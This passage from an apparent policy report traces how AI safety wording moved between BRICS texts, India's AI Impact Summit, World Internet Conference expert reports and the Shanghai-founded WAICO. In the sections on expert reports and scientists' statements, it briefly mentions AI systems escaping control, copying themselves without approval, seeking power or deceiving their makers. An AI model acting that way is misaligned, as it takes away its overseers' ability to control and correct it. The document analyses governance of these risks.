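The ministers' paragraph omits the Rio statement's references to AGI, human oversight, malicious use and the role of the UN in governing AI, and webindia123's account gives no sign that the leaders restored them. These topics are covered only by the promise to implement the Rio statement. In the main Rio declaration, the leaders had also written that "global governance of AI should mitigate potential risks", as quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations*. A year later, the ministers' paragraph refers instead to "international cooperation" and uses "global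 governance" only in the names of the Rio statement and the Shanghai meeting.

The additions are mostly practical. The leaders welcomed exchanges on AI and cybersecurity in finance, and stressed the value of yearly cyber exercises in which members practise responding to attacks together. Such exercises may do more to protect bank customers in these countries than another statement of principle, but they have little to do with the design or testing of advanced models.

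### Wording that passed between BRICS and the AI Impact Summit

Much of the BRICS paragraph comes from India's summit declaration of February 2026. The paragraph repeats five of the summit's seven themes, some nearly word for word.

| AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | BRICS foreign ministers, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| "democratizing AI resources" | "enhancing accessibility of AI resources" |
| "energy efficiency of AI systems" | "promoting energy efficiency of AI systems" |
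| "use of AI in science" | "fostering AI Science and Innovation" |
| "trustworthiness of AI systems" | "developing trustworthy AI technologies" |
| "use of AI for economic growth and social good" | "leveraging AI for economic growth and social good" |
| The summit "will contribute to strengthening international cooperation and multistakeholder approach" | The summit "will contribute to strengthening international cooperation" |

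The BRICS ministers reused language from the summit declaration. The summit came first, the list is specific, and India connects the two venues. The ministers also mention the summit by name, so a common source isn't needed to explain the overlap. Every BRICS member except South Africa had already endorsed the declaration, so reusing its language saved negotiating time. The ministers left out the "multistakeholder approach", which would have given companies and civil society a recognised role.

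Wording also travelled the other way, from the Rio statement to the New Delhi declaration. In Rio, BRICS leaders wrote that "robust infrastructure, meaningful connectivity, and digital inclusion are prerequisites" for deploying AI. The summit declaration published seven months later by India's Ministry of External Affairs reads "robust digital infrastructure and meaningful and affordable connectivity are prerequisites for deploying AI". "Meaningful connectivity" is common in UN documents, but the sentences are so similar in structure that the later one very probably derives from the earlier. India took part in both meetings, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi had publicly linked them. In PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*, he welcomes the Rio statement as a positive step and, in the next sentence, invites the other leaders to the summit. In February 2026 the United States thus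 endorsed a sentence that closely follows one from a group to which it does not belong.

All the borrowed language concerns development. The 2026 summit declaration omits the word "safety", whereas in their text of the same year the BRICS ministers wanted AI resources to be more accessible "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability" and referred to "mitigating potential risks", a phrase also used in the Rio statement. BRICS, which has no Western members, thus used slightly more safety language than the summit series that Britain founded to discuss safety. American objections to the word may explain the difference, since the United States had no say in the BRICS text. The BRICS safety language is still only a few words long and does not require any testing.

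The summit may also explain why "international cooperation" replaced "global governance". India had written a declaration that the United States, which rejects global governance of AI, was able to sign. By reusing that declaration's language in BRICS, Indian diplomats may have carried over a compromise with a government that is not a BRICS member. India's own preference for development over regulation could also explain the change.

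### Divisions among the members

Jiang lists several divisions that make a common policy difficult. The members have unequal AI industries, regulate in different ways, depend on Western technology to different degrees, and disagree about what AI sovereignty means. China and the UAE published national AI strategies in 2017, while Ethiopia and Iran did so only in 2024. The members also differ over the roles of the UN and regional bodies, although they put the UN at the centre of their joint statement. Jiang treats Western dominance in rule-making as a reason for BRICS to act together.

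WAICO, the new Shanghai-based organisation, is a test of how far the members will follow China. Accounts of the September declaration mention the Shanghai conference but not WAICO. One possible explanation is that consensus would have required India to endorse an institution based in a rival's largest city. Another is that the ministers had drafted the paragraph in May, before WAICO existed, and nobody wished to reopen it. Each government decides for itself whether to join WAICO, and supporting the conference does not make it a member.

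The members also have to decide how soon to regulate. In China Daily, Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology praised the Rio statement for forcing the world to ask how all countries can gain access to AI "before discussing its regulation". This goes further than the statement, in which the leaders listed "risk management frameworks" among the things poorer countries need to use AI well. The statement's position is more convincing, because a health ministry that adopts a diagnostic model is immediately exposed to its errors and so needs people who can check the model from the start.

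### Do BRICS texts change anything?

A sceptic could reasonably answer that they do not. The Rio statement has no enforcement mechanism, and the 2026 promise to "implement" it came without a plan, budget or division of work. China would probably have trained foreign officials anyway, since it also does so through the UN. No BRICS government is known to have introduced an independent audit or changed its rules on advanced models because of the statement. The summit declarations from Paris and New Delhi have the same weaknesses, so these weaknesses are not a reason to take BRICS less seriously than those summits.

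The texts could still have an effect through other institutions. In July 2026 the members signed an agreement in Bengaluru to cooperate on standards, which China Daily describes as their first joint attempt to shape international AI standards. Technical standards often end up in contracts and regulations, so a shared position on them could eventually bind companies in a way that a declaration does not. The leaders had already warned in Rio that standards should not keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market, which suggests that access will be a priority in this work too. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reports that in October representatives of the members' parliaments also backed equitable access to AI for the Global South.

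China takes over the chair in 2027 and will host the next summit, with the declared support of the other leaders (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). The UN's Global Dialogue meets again that May, and the BRICS members have promised to coordinate their positions in such forums. China could use the year to restore the language on human control, which it has favoured since 2023, or to seek an endorsement of WAICO, but it will need India's agreement for either.

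## The World Internet Conference and the expert reports around it

BRICS can publish anything on AI only if every member government consents. The World Internet Conference (WIC) doesn't need such consent because its members are companies, institutions and individuals. The specialists on its AI committee can therefore sign proposals that no foreign ministry has endorsed. If Chinese and Western scientists have brought safety ideas into a Chinese-led venue, those ideas should be easiest to see in WIC's expert reports. They are less certain to reach the texts that WIC's organisers present on the main stage.

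### A conference built on cyber sovereignty

WIC began as a yearly conference in Wuzhen, a town in Zhejiang province. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and the provincial government held the first one in November 2014. On its last night, the organisers slid a draft declaration under delegates' hotel room doors and asked for comments by morning. The draft urged countries to respect one another's "internet sovereignty". Some foreign delegates objected, and the conference closed without adopting it.

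Cyber sovereignty is the doctrine that each state may decide how to run and regulate the internet within its borders, without outside interference. Xi Jinping made it the first of his four principles for the internet at the second Wuzhen conference, in December 2015. The main rival is the "multistakeholder" approach, in which engineers, companies and civil society share decisions with governments.

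Critics say the doctrine is a justification for censorship. Before the 2015 conference, Amnesty International urged technology companies to reject China's position, which it saw as an attempt to spread repressive rules abroad. Lu Wei, then head of the regulator, answered that "censorship" was the wrong word. He said China managed the internet and had learned how from developed Western countries. Xi argued at the conference that order guarantees freedom online.

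Lu was right that every government regulates the internet to some extent, but his answer did not address the critics' complaint about how much China blocks and how little its citizens can do about it. At the first conference, guests in Wuzhen could open foreign websites that most people in China could not.

WIC became an international organisation in July 2022, headquartered in Beijing. China Daily (2025) names six founders: Alibaba, Tencent, the research institute Zhijiang Lab, two Chinese bodies that handle network emergencies and internet addresses, and GSMA, the global association of mobile operators. Only GSMA is from outside China, and the two network bodies are under China's internet regulator. Zhuang Rongwen chaired WIC in its first years while also running the regulator, and WIC's secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of the regulator. WIC's headline texts are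 therefore unlikely to contradict the regulator's policies, though these ties do not mean that officials dictate what its experts write.

Many foreign organisations still attend. The November 2026 summit had about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions, and ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries held their own meeting on AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). IBM and AMD were among the companies that received awards. At the opening, UN Under-Secretary-General Li Junhua called for strong multistakeholder internet governance and the protection of human rights. This is close to what WIC's critics want, so the organisers evidently tolerate such language from guests.

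### Who wrote the 2025 safety report

WIC set up its AI committee in 2024, with programmes on standards, industry, and safety and governance. Zeng Yi, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, co-led the safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a University of Cambridge research programme on AI's long-term effects. They presented its main product, the report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), at the Wuzhen summit on 8 November 2025. The report proposed a worldwide system for managing AI risk with the United Nations at its centre.

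The contributors came from more than 40 organisations, most of them Chinese. These included Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which runs the secretariat of the alliance behind the Chinese company pledges. The foreign contributors included the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and specialists from Brazil, Germany, Russia and Sri Lanka. No American developer of frontier AI is listed.

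The writing group was narrower, with 14 members who all came from Chinese research institutions or WIC itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped lead the project, but he and the other foreign experts are not listed among the writers. They probably had more influence through discussion and comments than through drafting.

### What the experts proposed

Zeng and colleagues sort the dangers of AI into three groups. The first comes from how quickly and unpredictably the technology develops, improving by the month while international rules take years. The second is misuse, such as fraud with faked voices and faces. The third is "major global risks", which could spread from one country's power grid or banks to the rest of the world, or threaten "even human survival".

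Loss of control belongs to the third group. The experts expect the danger to grow as companies move towards artificial general intelligence and possibly superintelligence. They want governments to agree to work together on the risk of AI "running out of human control", and to set requirements for using AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology. This is much closer to the Bletchley Declaration than to the BRICS leaders' statement of four months earlier, which described the danger of general intelligence as ownership by a few actors.

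The report ends with a table of 25 proposed mechanisms, ten of them on risk. It pairs each mechanism with an example from another field, and those for the most serious dangers are surprisingly strict.

| Proposal | What it would involve | Model from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on runaway AI | Talks among governments on keeping AI under human oversight | Biological and chemical weapons conventions |
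| Monitoring of frontier models | Tests of capabilities and misuse risks, with reporting across borders | The duty to notify other states of a nuclear accident |
| Rules for critical resources | Coordinated management of computing power, data, algorithms and chips | World trade, aviation and shipping rules |
| Emergency response | Suspending risky experiments, halting the release of models, freezing money | The World Health Organization's emergency committees |

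The emergency proposal goes further than anything governments had accepted at the AI summits. Under the experts' plan, if a laboratory's experimental model began copying itself to computers in several countries, governments would already have a procedure for stopping the experiment and cutting off its funding. At Seoul, each company had promised only to stop its own work when it judged that necessary.

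But Zeng and colleagues do not specify what would count as an emergency, who could declare one, or how other countries could make the United States or China comply. In health emergencies, the World Health Organization's committees advise its director-general, who can declare an emergency and recommend measures but cannot force governments to carry them out. A similar body for AI might give a useful warning but be unable to make governments act on it.

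The report's safety proposals are also in some tension with its politics. Like Chinese diplomats, the experts criticise export controls, "technological blockades" and rule-making by "small cliques". Yet their own emergency plan includes "restricting financial flows and technology diffusion". They could reply that limits agreed at the UN differ from limits that one power imposes on its rival. That distinction is fair in principle but would be hard to apply in a real emergency, because the countries most able to restrict a dangerous technology are the ones that make the chips.

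Another proposal would tie a country's international reputation to an ongoing assessment of its participation, to discourage "arbitrary withdrawal". The experts complain that some major countries dominate or leave international efforts as they please. They don't name any, but the United States had declined to sign the Paris statement nine months earlier. The assessment could also embarrass China if it covered Chinese companies' unpublished safety frameworks.

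### What the experts carried, and from where

The sources are easy to trace because the report has more than 120 footnotes. Zeng and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments, the Paris statement and the International AI Safety Report. They also cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which they describe as linking a frontier model's capabilities to the risks it may pose. Another source is the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, whose signatories wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority.

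This publication passes the carrier test better than any other Chinese text on AI safety, because we know who led the work, who contributed and what they had read. Western ideas about frontier risk therefore reached a Chinese-led organisation's publication, and a Cambridge researcher jointly led the work on it.

But the experts use those ideas selectively. They place the Chinese industry pledge beside the Western companies' frameworks as another example of self-regulation, without mentioning that the pledge has no thresholds for severe risk and no promise to stop. They also do not ask companies to adopt such thresholds. Some of their Western sources support positions that Beijing already held. For example, they draw on work from the American think tanks RAND and Brookings to argue that AI export controls have failed to stop the technology from spreading and may harm the countries that impose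 them.

The concern about loss of control did not necessarily come to WIC from the West either. Zeng helped to write the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which encouraged research on the potential risks of general intelligence and superintelligence. In July 2023, more than three months before the Bletchley summit, he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. He had been making the argument in Chinese and international venues for years, and the AI summits produced more documents for him to cite.

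Zeng, Hall and three other contributors to the report, Anna Abramova, Jimena Viveros and Zhang Linghan, had also met through the UN, as members of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The WIC experts repeat that body's finding on how many countries had no part in major AI initiatives, and their own plan gives a guiding role to the scientific panel it proposed. There is better evidence that their design for the global system drew on the advisory body than that it drew on Bletchley.

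### The scientists' joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a more direct collaboration between Chinese and Western scientists. The conveners of these small, private meetings include Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Participants sign a statement in their own names. Zeng and colleagues briefly mention the series as a way to build scientific agreement on extreme risks.

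In the first statement, from Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the participants asked governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted red lines, with immediate shutdown for any system that crossed one. In Beijing in March 2024, they listed five. An AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September, they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to give convincing evidence of safety before releasing powerful models.

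These statements are far more specific than government declarations praising "trustworthy AI", and the scientists who signed them had no need to please each other's governments. But none of them could commit a state, which is the statements' main weakness as evidence of a norm.

The red lines have the clearest route into a semi-official text. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, proposed scientific agreement on red lines in its founding document in 2025. Two of its advocates, Yao and Xue Lan, had signed the Beijing statement the year before. The timing, the shared people and the fairly specific idea suggest a link between the two texts. But CnAISDA did not adopt the statement's five red lines. It proposed that experts seek agreement on red lines, which the scientists in Beijing had already reached among themselves.

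The case that the Dialogues influenced company pledges is weaker. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing two months before Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments. Contact with the scientists may have made him more willing to join. But the thresholds in the Seoul text resemble the safety plans that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023, so they could have been written without the Dialogues.

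The scientists called for emergency preparedness in Venice, and the WIC experts developed the idea in 2025. In July 2026 Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and "emergency response" systems for AI, in a speech that Xinhua summarised. His list follows an established formula of Chinese regulation, so the resemblance doesn't show that he took the idea from the scientists. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already has a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The scientists may have helped officials to see why the formula should cover advanced AI.

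The proposal to register open-source copies has had the least success. None of the AI summit declarations included it, and the Chinese companies pledged only "appropriate safety measures" for open model releases. Since then, open models have become a major Chinese export, which has made the proposal harder for any Chinese venue to adopt.

### Openness as the theme of 2026

WIC's organisers made open source the main theme of the Wuzhen summit from 2 to 5 November 2026. By then, users around the world had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to Economic Daily, a state newspaper. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for over 4 billion of those. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told the summit that only open source can make AI widely available.

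The summit's main result was the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. It contains 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. The summit's own summaries, carried by Science and Technology Daily and Tang (2026) in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识*, do not give the number of proposals under each heading, so it is unclear how many fall under security and trustworthiness, the heading that covers safety.

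The organisers said much more about sharing AI resources. The Initiative warns that the concentration of computing power, data and talent in a few countries and companies could create a new digital divide. It proposes shared pools of computing power, shared high-quality datasets and a seed fund for open-source projects, and aims to help countries in the Global South build local applications on open models, according to Cailian Press. The Shanghai office of the internet regulator promoted the 18 proposals in an infographic as an answer to how global AI can become open.

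BRICS leaders made the same complaint about concentration in 2025, but the remedy here is more practical. A university in Kenya that cannot afford to train a large model can download one, adapt it to Swahili and run it on its own machines. It would not have to send its data abroad or worry that a foreign supplier might cut it off. The proposals also suit Chinese companies, since developers who build on a free Chinese model may later pay for Chinese cloud services. That commercial motive is compatible with wanting to widen access, and the university would benefit either way.

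### What developers said about open models

Whatever the Initiative contains on open models, their risks were actively discussed at the summit. Zhao (2026), in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*, reported a main-stage discussion among developers of these models. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, pointed out that closed models can also cause harm, but accepted that open release may make the problem bigger. Gao also described colleagues' efforts to analyse models and limit some of the abilities of those they release.

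Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen models, was more specific about the risks of open models. A developer cannot recall an open model after release, so a fault that a company could fix overnight in a closed system may survive in thousands of copies. An open model also lacks the protections a company can put around its own service, such as filters on what users ask. Its safety depends on what the developer trained into it, which others can remove. Finally, open release spreads AI faster, leaving less time to manage the consequences.

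Many Western safety researchers make essentially this argument, but it is notable coming from one of the world's largest publishers of open models. Neither engineer concluded that companies should keep their most capable models closed. Gao's approach of limiting particular abilities before release is a middle course. It could work well for dangers that developers can identify in advance, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens, but less well for those they discover only after millions of downloads.

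Other speakers also wanted limits. Wang Jian, who heads Zhijiang Lab and sits on the UN's scientific panel, warned that open source does not mean having no boundaries. The Ghanaian internet pioneer Nii Quaynor accepted restrictions on openness to protect privacy and security, if they are legitimate, proportionate and transparent. His conditions would restrain governments as well as developers, which is notable at a conference founded on cyber sovereignty.

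### From the committee to the main stage

The experts' work has gained some standing within WIC. Zeng was a co-chair of its AI committee in 2025 and had become chair by the 2026 summit. According to an automated news summary on the financial site JRJ, the committee held a seminar on managing frontier risks in Beijing in July 2026, where Ren and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, spoke. WIC also released a new report at the summit, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, according to Tang. Its title includes "frontier AI", a term that China's 2023 Initiative did not use.

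The term's progress is good evidence that WIC's specialists have adopted a concept from the AI summits. But WIC published the frontier report separately from the Action Initiative, and its secretary-general presented the Initiative as the product of the main forum. Ren's account of the summit stressed the theory and practice of open-source AI. WIC's experts therefore have a secure place to write about severe risk, but the organisers' main message is about access.

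The 2025 report and the 2026 Initiative also treat open technology differently. Zeng and colleagues listed open-source algorithms, computing power and data as "highly sensitive areas" that need international rules to reduce misuse at its source. A year later, the Initiative called for a fund to produce more open-source AI. The two aims can coexist if the fund supports modest models for farming or translation and the rules cover only the most capable ones, but none of the published accounts of the Initiative describes an attempt to draw that line.

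Zeng's proposals in November 2026 suggest that much remains undone. In an interview with Guangming Online, he called for countries to notify one another of AI safety incidents, so that a failure in one country is not repeated in others. The 2025 report had proposed such reporting a year earlier, using nuclear accidents as its model. He also suggested that governments promptly warn companies about hazards in their systems, as a public service. Regulators might prefer this to an international duty to disclose, because it gives the government a helpful role and reveals nothing to foreigners.

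WIC has no member states to bind, so it could not impose a duty to notify even if its organisers adopted the idea. Hu Naying of CAICT, who contributed to the 2025 report, said in Science and Technology Daily that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union write technical standards, while meetings such as Wuzhen bring different groups together to build agreement. On that view, the experts' proposals will have a practical effect only if some other institution takes them up. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the Union's study group on security, hoped that Wuzhen would do more to coordinate standards.

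## The Shanghai conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai, unlike in Wuzhen, China has founded an institution that states can join, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), Chinese leaders turned the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative first into an action plan and then into WAICO.

### From a speech to an organisation

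WAIC began in 2018, mainly as a showcase for technology. In July 2024 China added a high-level meeting on governance, and the conference issued the Shanghai Declaration, a general statement of principles. On 26 July 2025 the conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), and Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said the new organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

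Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 Chinese officials were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, the day before the next WAIC opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

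Guterres was right about the origins, but the content has changed since the Initiative. The main text of the 2026 conference is the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which the Chinese news site Jiemian published. Neither it nor the 2025 plan repeats the Initiative's demand for prudence in military AI or its attack on "unilateral coercive measures". China's complaint about export controls now appears as a wish for stable supply chains and fewer technology barriers. The softer wording probably suits China because it is recruiting members, many of which also do business with the United States.

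The safety language changed too, and not always in the same direction.

| Subject | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Chair's Statement, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Controllability", with no controller named | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Testing | "A testing and assessment system" | "A risk testing and evaluation system"; mutual recognition of assessments | No clause |
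| Emergencies | No mechanism | Information-sharing and emergency response | Emergency response systems, including global ones |
| Malicious use | Terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals | Tracing of AI services to prevent misuse | Terrorists, extremists and organised criminals |
| Leading developers | No special duty | No special duty | Prudent research, guardrails and safe deployment |
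| AI agents | No mention | No mention | Limits on authority, tracing and risk alerts |

### Safety in the 2025 plan

Most of the Action Plan's 13 sections are about infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries. The tenth, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, tiered management, a system for testing and evaluation, and more research on making AI interpretable. It also calls on countries to share information about threats and develop an emergency response. Nearly every sentence begins with "we need to", so no particular ministry, company or laboratory is obliged to act.

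Other sections recommend a few safety measures. Public bodies that use AI in health care, education or transport should assess its safety regularly, open-source communities should have technical safety guidelines, and only "non-sensitive" technology should flow freely between countries. That last qualification is unusual in a Chinese text on openness, and the text does not specify which technology is sensitive.

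The most practical proposal is in the capacity-building section, where China encourages the leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, a Kenyan regulator could rely on a Chinese laboratory's test of a diagnostic model instead of paying for its own. But the regulator would also be accepting the laboratory's choice of what to test for, and Chinese testers have so far given loss of control a fairly low priority.

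The plan has no section on the most powerful models, and the company pledges relaunched at the same conference did not single them out either.

### The two plans of July 2026

China released two more action plans during the 2026 conference. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, issued the one on cooperation and development together with other departments. It covers data, computing power, ecosystems, industry, talent, rules and standards, governance, and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

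Security comes up mainly as an area for "stronger cooperation". Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) gives more detail on the commercial side: trustworthy spaces for moving data across borders, transnational platforms for industry, and standardised use of AI agents. Pan Helin, an adviser to the industry ministry, told the newspaper that the plan balances development with security. Judging by state media reports, it leans heavily towards development, which is unsurprising in a document from an economic planner.

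The other plan, on the international governance of AI ethics, may contain more about safety. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, it covers ethics throughout AI's life cycle and the prevention of risks by category and level, and urges governments to coordinate their policies. UN resolutions in 2024 had already listed the stages of the life cycle, and China had proposed risk levels in 2023. CCTV mentions no duty for developers and no body to check compliance.

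### What the Chair's Statement asks for

A chair's statement is weaker than a declaration because the host issues it and nobody else has to sign. More than 100 countries and international organisations sent representatives to Shanghai, but attending did not commit them to the statement's 15 points. The statement is more useful as a guide to Chinese policy, and four of its points are about safety.

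The seventh calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems, the same list Xi gave in his speech. It also restores the sentence on human control that the 2025 plan had left out. As in 2023, the text doesn't explain how people might lose control or how a developer could show that people still have it. The sentence is also less precise about who is responsible. The Initiative placed the duty on organisations that research and develop AI, while the Chair's Statement assigns it to "we".

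The tenth point of the Chair's Statement returns to emergency response, this time "on a global scale". Experts at the World Internet Conference had proposed a similar emergency plan eight months earlier, but they wanted it to halt dangerous experiments and model releases. The Chair's Statement links its mechanism to terrorists, extremists and criminal groups, so it does not clearly cover a laboratory that loses control of its own model.

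The ninth point, on AI agents, is the most concrete. Agents "must" have defined authority, limits on their behaviour, and mechanisms to trace what they do and warn of risks. For example, a company might let an agent book travel up to a fixed sum but bar it from the payroll, log its every action, and alert a manager if it tries to exceed those limits. The statement also calls for better "endogenous" security, a Chinese term for protection built into a system rather than added around it.

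Some of this has Chinese precedents. The 2025 plan suggested tracing AI services, and the first Chinese company pledge touched on controlling agents. The conference's chair returned to the subject in 2026, in stronger language but without company signatures.

The Chair's Statement surprisingly omits testing, without which nobody can tell whether a guardrail works. The Initiative, the 2025 plan and the main texts from both Bletchley Park and Seoul had included it. In Shanghai, Guterres asked countries to recognise common standards for testing models, identifying risks and deciding liability, according to an automated summary from Caixin Global (2026). The Statement does support mutual recognition of standards in general.

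### Guardrails for frontier models: borrowed, or prompted by events?

The eighth point departs furthest from earlier Chinese diplomacy. It warns that advances in frontier AI may threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It therefore calls on "global leading AI enterprises" to be prudent in research, give large language models "necessary guardrails", deploy frontier models safely and guard against systemic risks.

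The idea that leading developers have special duties was central to the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, and to the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu signed. It does not appear in the Initiative or the 2025 plan. The timing is consistent with borrowing, and many people could have passed the idea on, including Chinese officials who had been at Bletchley Park and the specialists who brought the term "frontier AI" into the World Internet Conference.

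China accepted the language of frontier risk in November 2023 but then left it out of its main diplomatic texts for more than two and a half years. Borrowing therefore does not explain the timing, and something else must have made the language useful in 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told CCTV that the emphasis on preventing risk stood out that year, and linked it to the security hazards that AI's rapid development had brought over the previous year.

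The choice of threats supports Xiao's explanation. The clause on frontier models in the Chair's Statement discusses power grids and banks, rather than the biological weapons and loss of control that a Bletchley signatory would have expected. It also refers to "the security of and in the use of ICTs", a set phrase from the UN's cybersecurity negotiations. The drafters seem to have fitted frontier AI into an existing Chinese and UN concern about attacks on computer networks. Chinese tests of coding models had already raised the same concern.

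Most likely, the summits and the scientists around them supplied a vocabulary and the idea of singling out the leading developers, and new capabilities gave Beijing a reason to use both. No drafting record is public, so how much each influence mattered is a matter of judgement.

The clause is much weaker than the Seoul commitments. It sets no thresholds, requires no published framework and includes no promise to withhold a model that cannot be made safe. Companies decide for themselves which guardrails are "necessary". It is also unclear which companies China had in mind. Most of the strongest models are American, but TNW reported in *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that few major US technology companies appeared at the conference. If the request was meant for those companies, it placed no burden on China.

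If the clause also applies to Chinese developers, the Chair's Statement omits the well-known problem that users can remove an open model's guardrails. Its third point encourages open-source development "in a responsible manner" and respects companies' "independent choices", which lets developers decide whether to publish their models.

Zhipu's staged release and ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia AI reported that autumn, are consistent with the clause. But both companies also had commercial reasons for caution, and Chinese regulators were tightening their guidance at the same time, so these steps are only weak evidence that the Shanghai text changed anyone's conduct.

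### Who joined WAICO, and who did not

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. TNW, drawing on Reuters, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries in addition to those in Europe and Latin America. These add up to 28 countries, so China is presumably the 29th. Caixin Global reports that Ethiopia and Cameroon are among the African founders.

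*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a think tank in central Europe, describes the signatories as countries in the Global South. Most of them are, but Russia, Belarus and Serbia are not. CCTV reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number of founding members at 38, one more than the combined total from the two rounds of signing.

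According to TNW's regional count, the United States, Canada, Britain and all European Union members did not join. Among the BRICS countries, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Russia signed at the start, and Iran joined two weeks later. India, which chaired BRICS that year, is not among the members named by the ministry or in the press reports.

More than 140 countries sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity-building in 2024, nearly four times as many as have signed the WAICO agreement. Joining a treaty organisation takes more work than sponsoring a resolution, so some may join later. But the gap suggests that many governments want the help China offers but may not want to join an organisation it hosts.

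A country can join WAICO without siding with China against the United States. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's AI minister, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks after signing the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington, as reported in Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then told the Shanghai conference that AI governance was a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition. He offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia in Kazakhstan, and Ak Zhaiyk, a Kazakh newspaper, reported that he had also proposed Astana for the organisation's first meeting. Belonging to both groups is a sensible policy for a country that lies between Russia and China and also wants American technology.

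### What the organisation is for

WAICO's supporters have described its work in several ways:

- Ma Zhaoxu, in July 2025, expected it to begin with technical and ethical guidelines.
- The founding agreement, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised it, is meant to promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".
- RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source.
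- The Chair's Statement gives the aim as closing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and does not mention safety in its passage on WAICO.
- The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, promised in November 2026 to focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

These tasks are compatible, but they call for different kinds of organisation. Training officials takes money and teachers. Harmonising standards requires members to accept decisions they may dislike, so the voting rules matter a great deal. Setting safety rules would also require a way to check whether developers had followed them.

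The official announcements set out WAICO's purposes and principles, including equality among members and respect for sovereignty, but give no voting rules, budget, scale of contributions or duties for members. China's legislature published its decision to ratify the agreement without attaching the text. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, cited the agreement's second article, on WAICO's purposes and functions, in August, so the text is not secret. Still, most people who want to judge the organisation have had to rely on summaries by member governments.

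Under a proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, a stronger WAICO would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance, help to transfer technology and prevent concentration, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the precedent. The official summaries of WAICO do not describe any monitoring power. At the 2025 conference, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks.

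### Ratification

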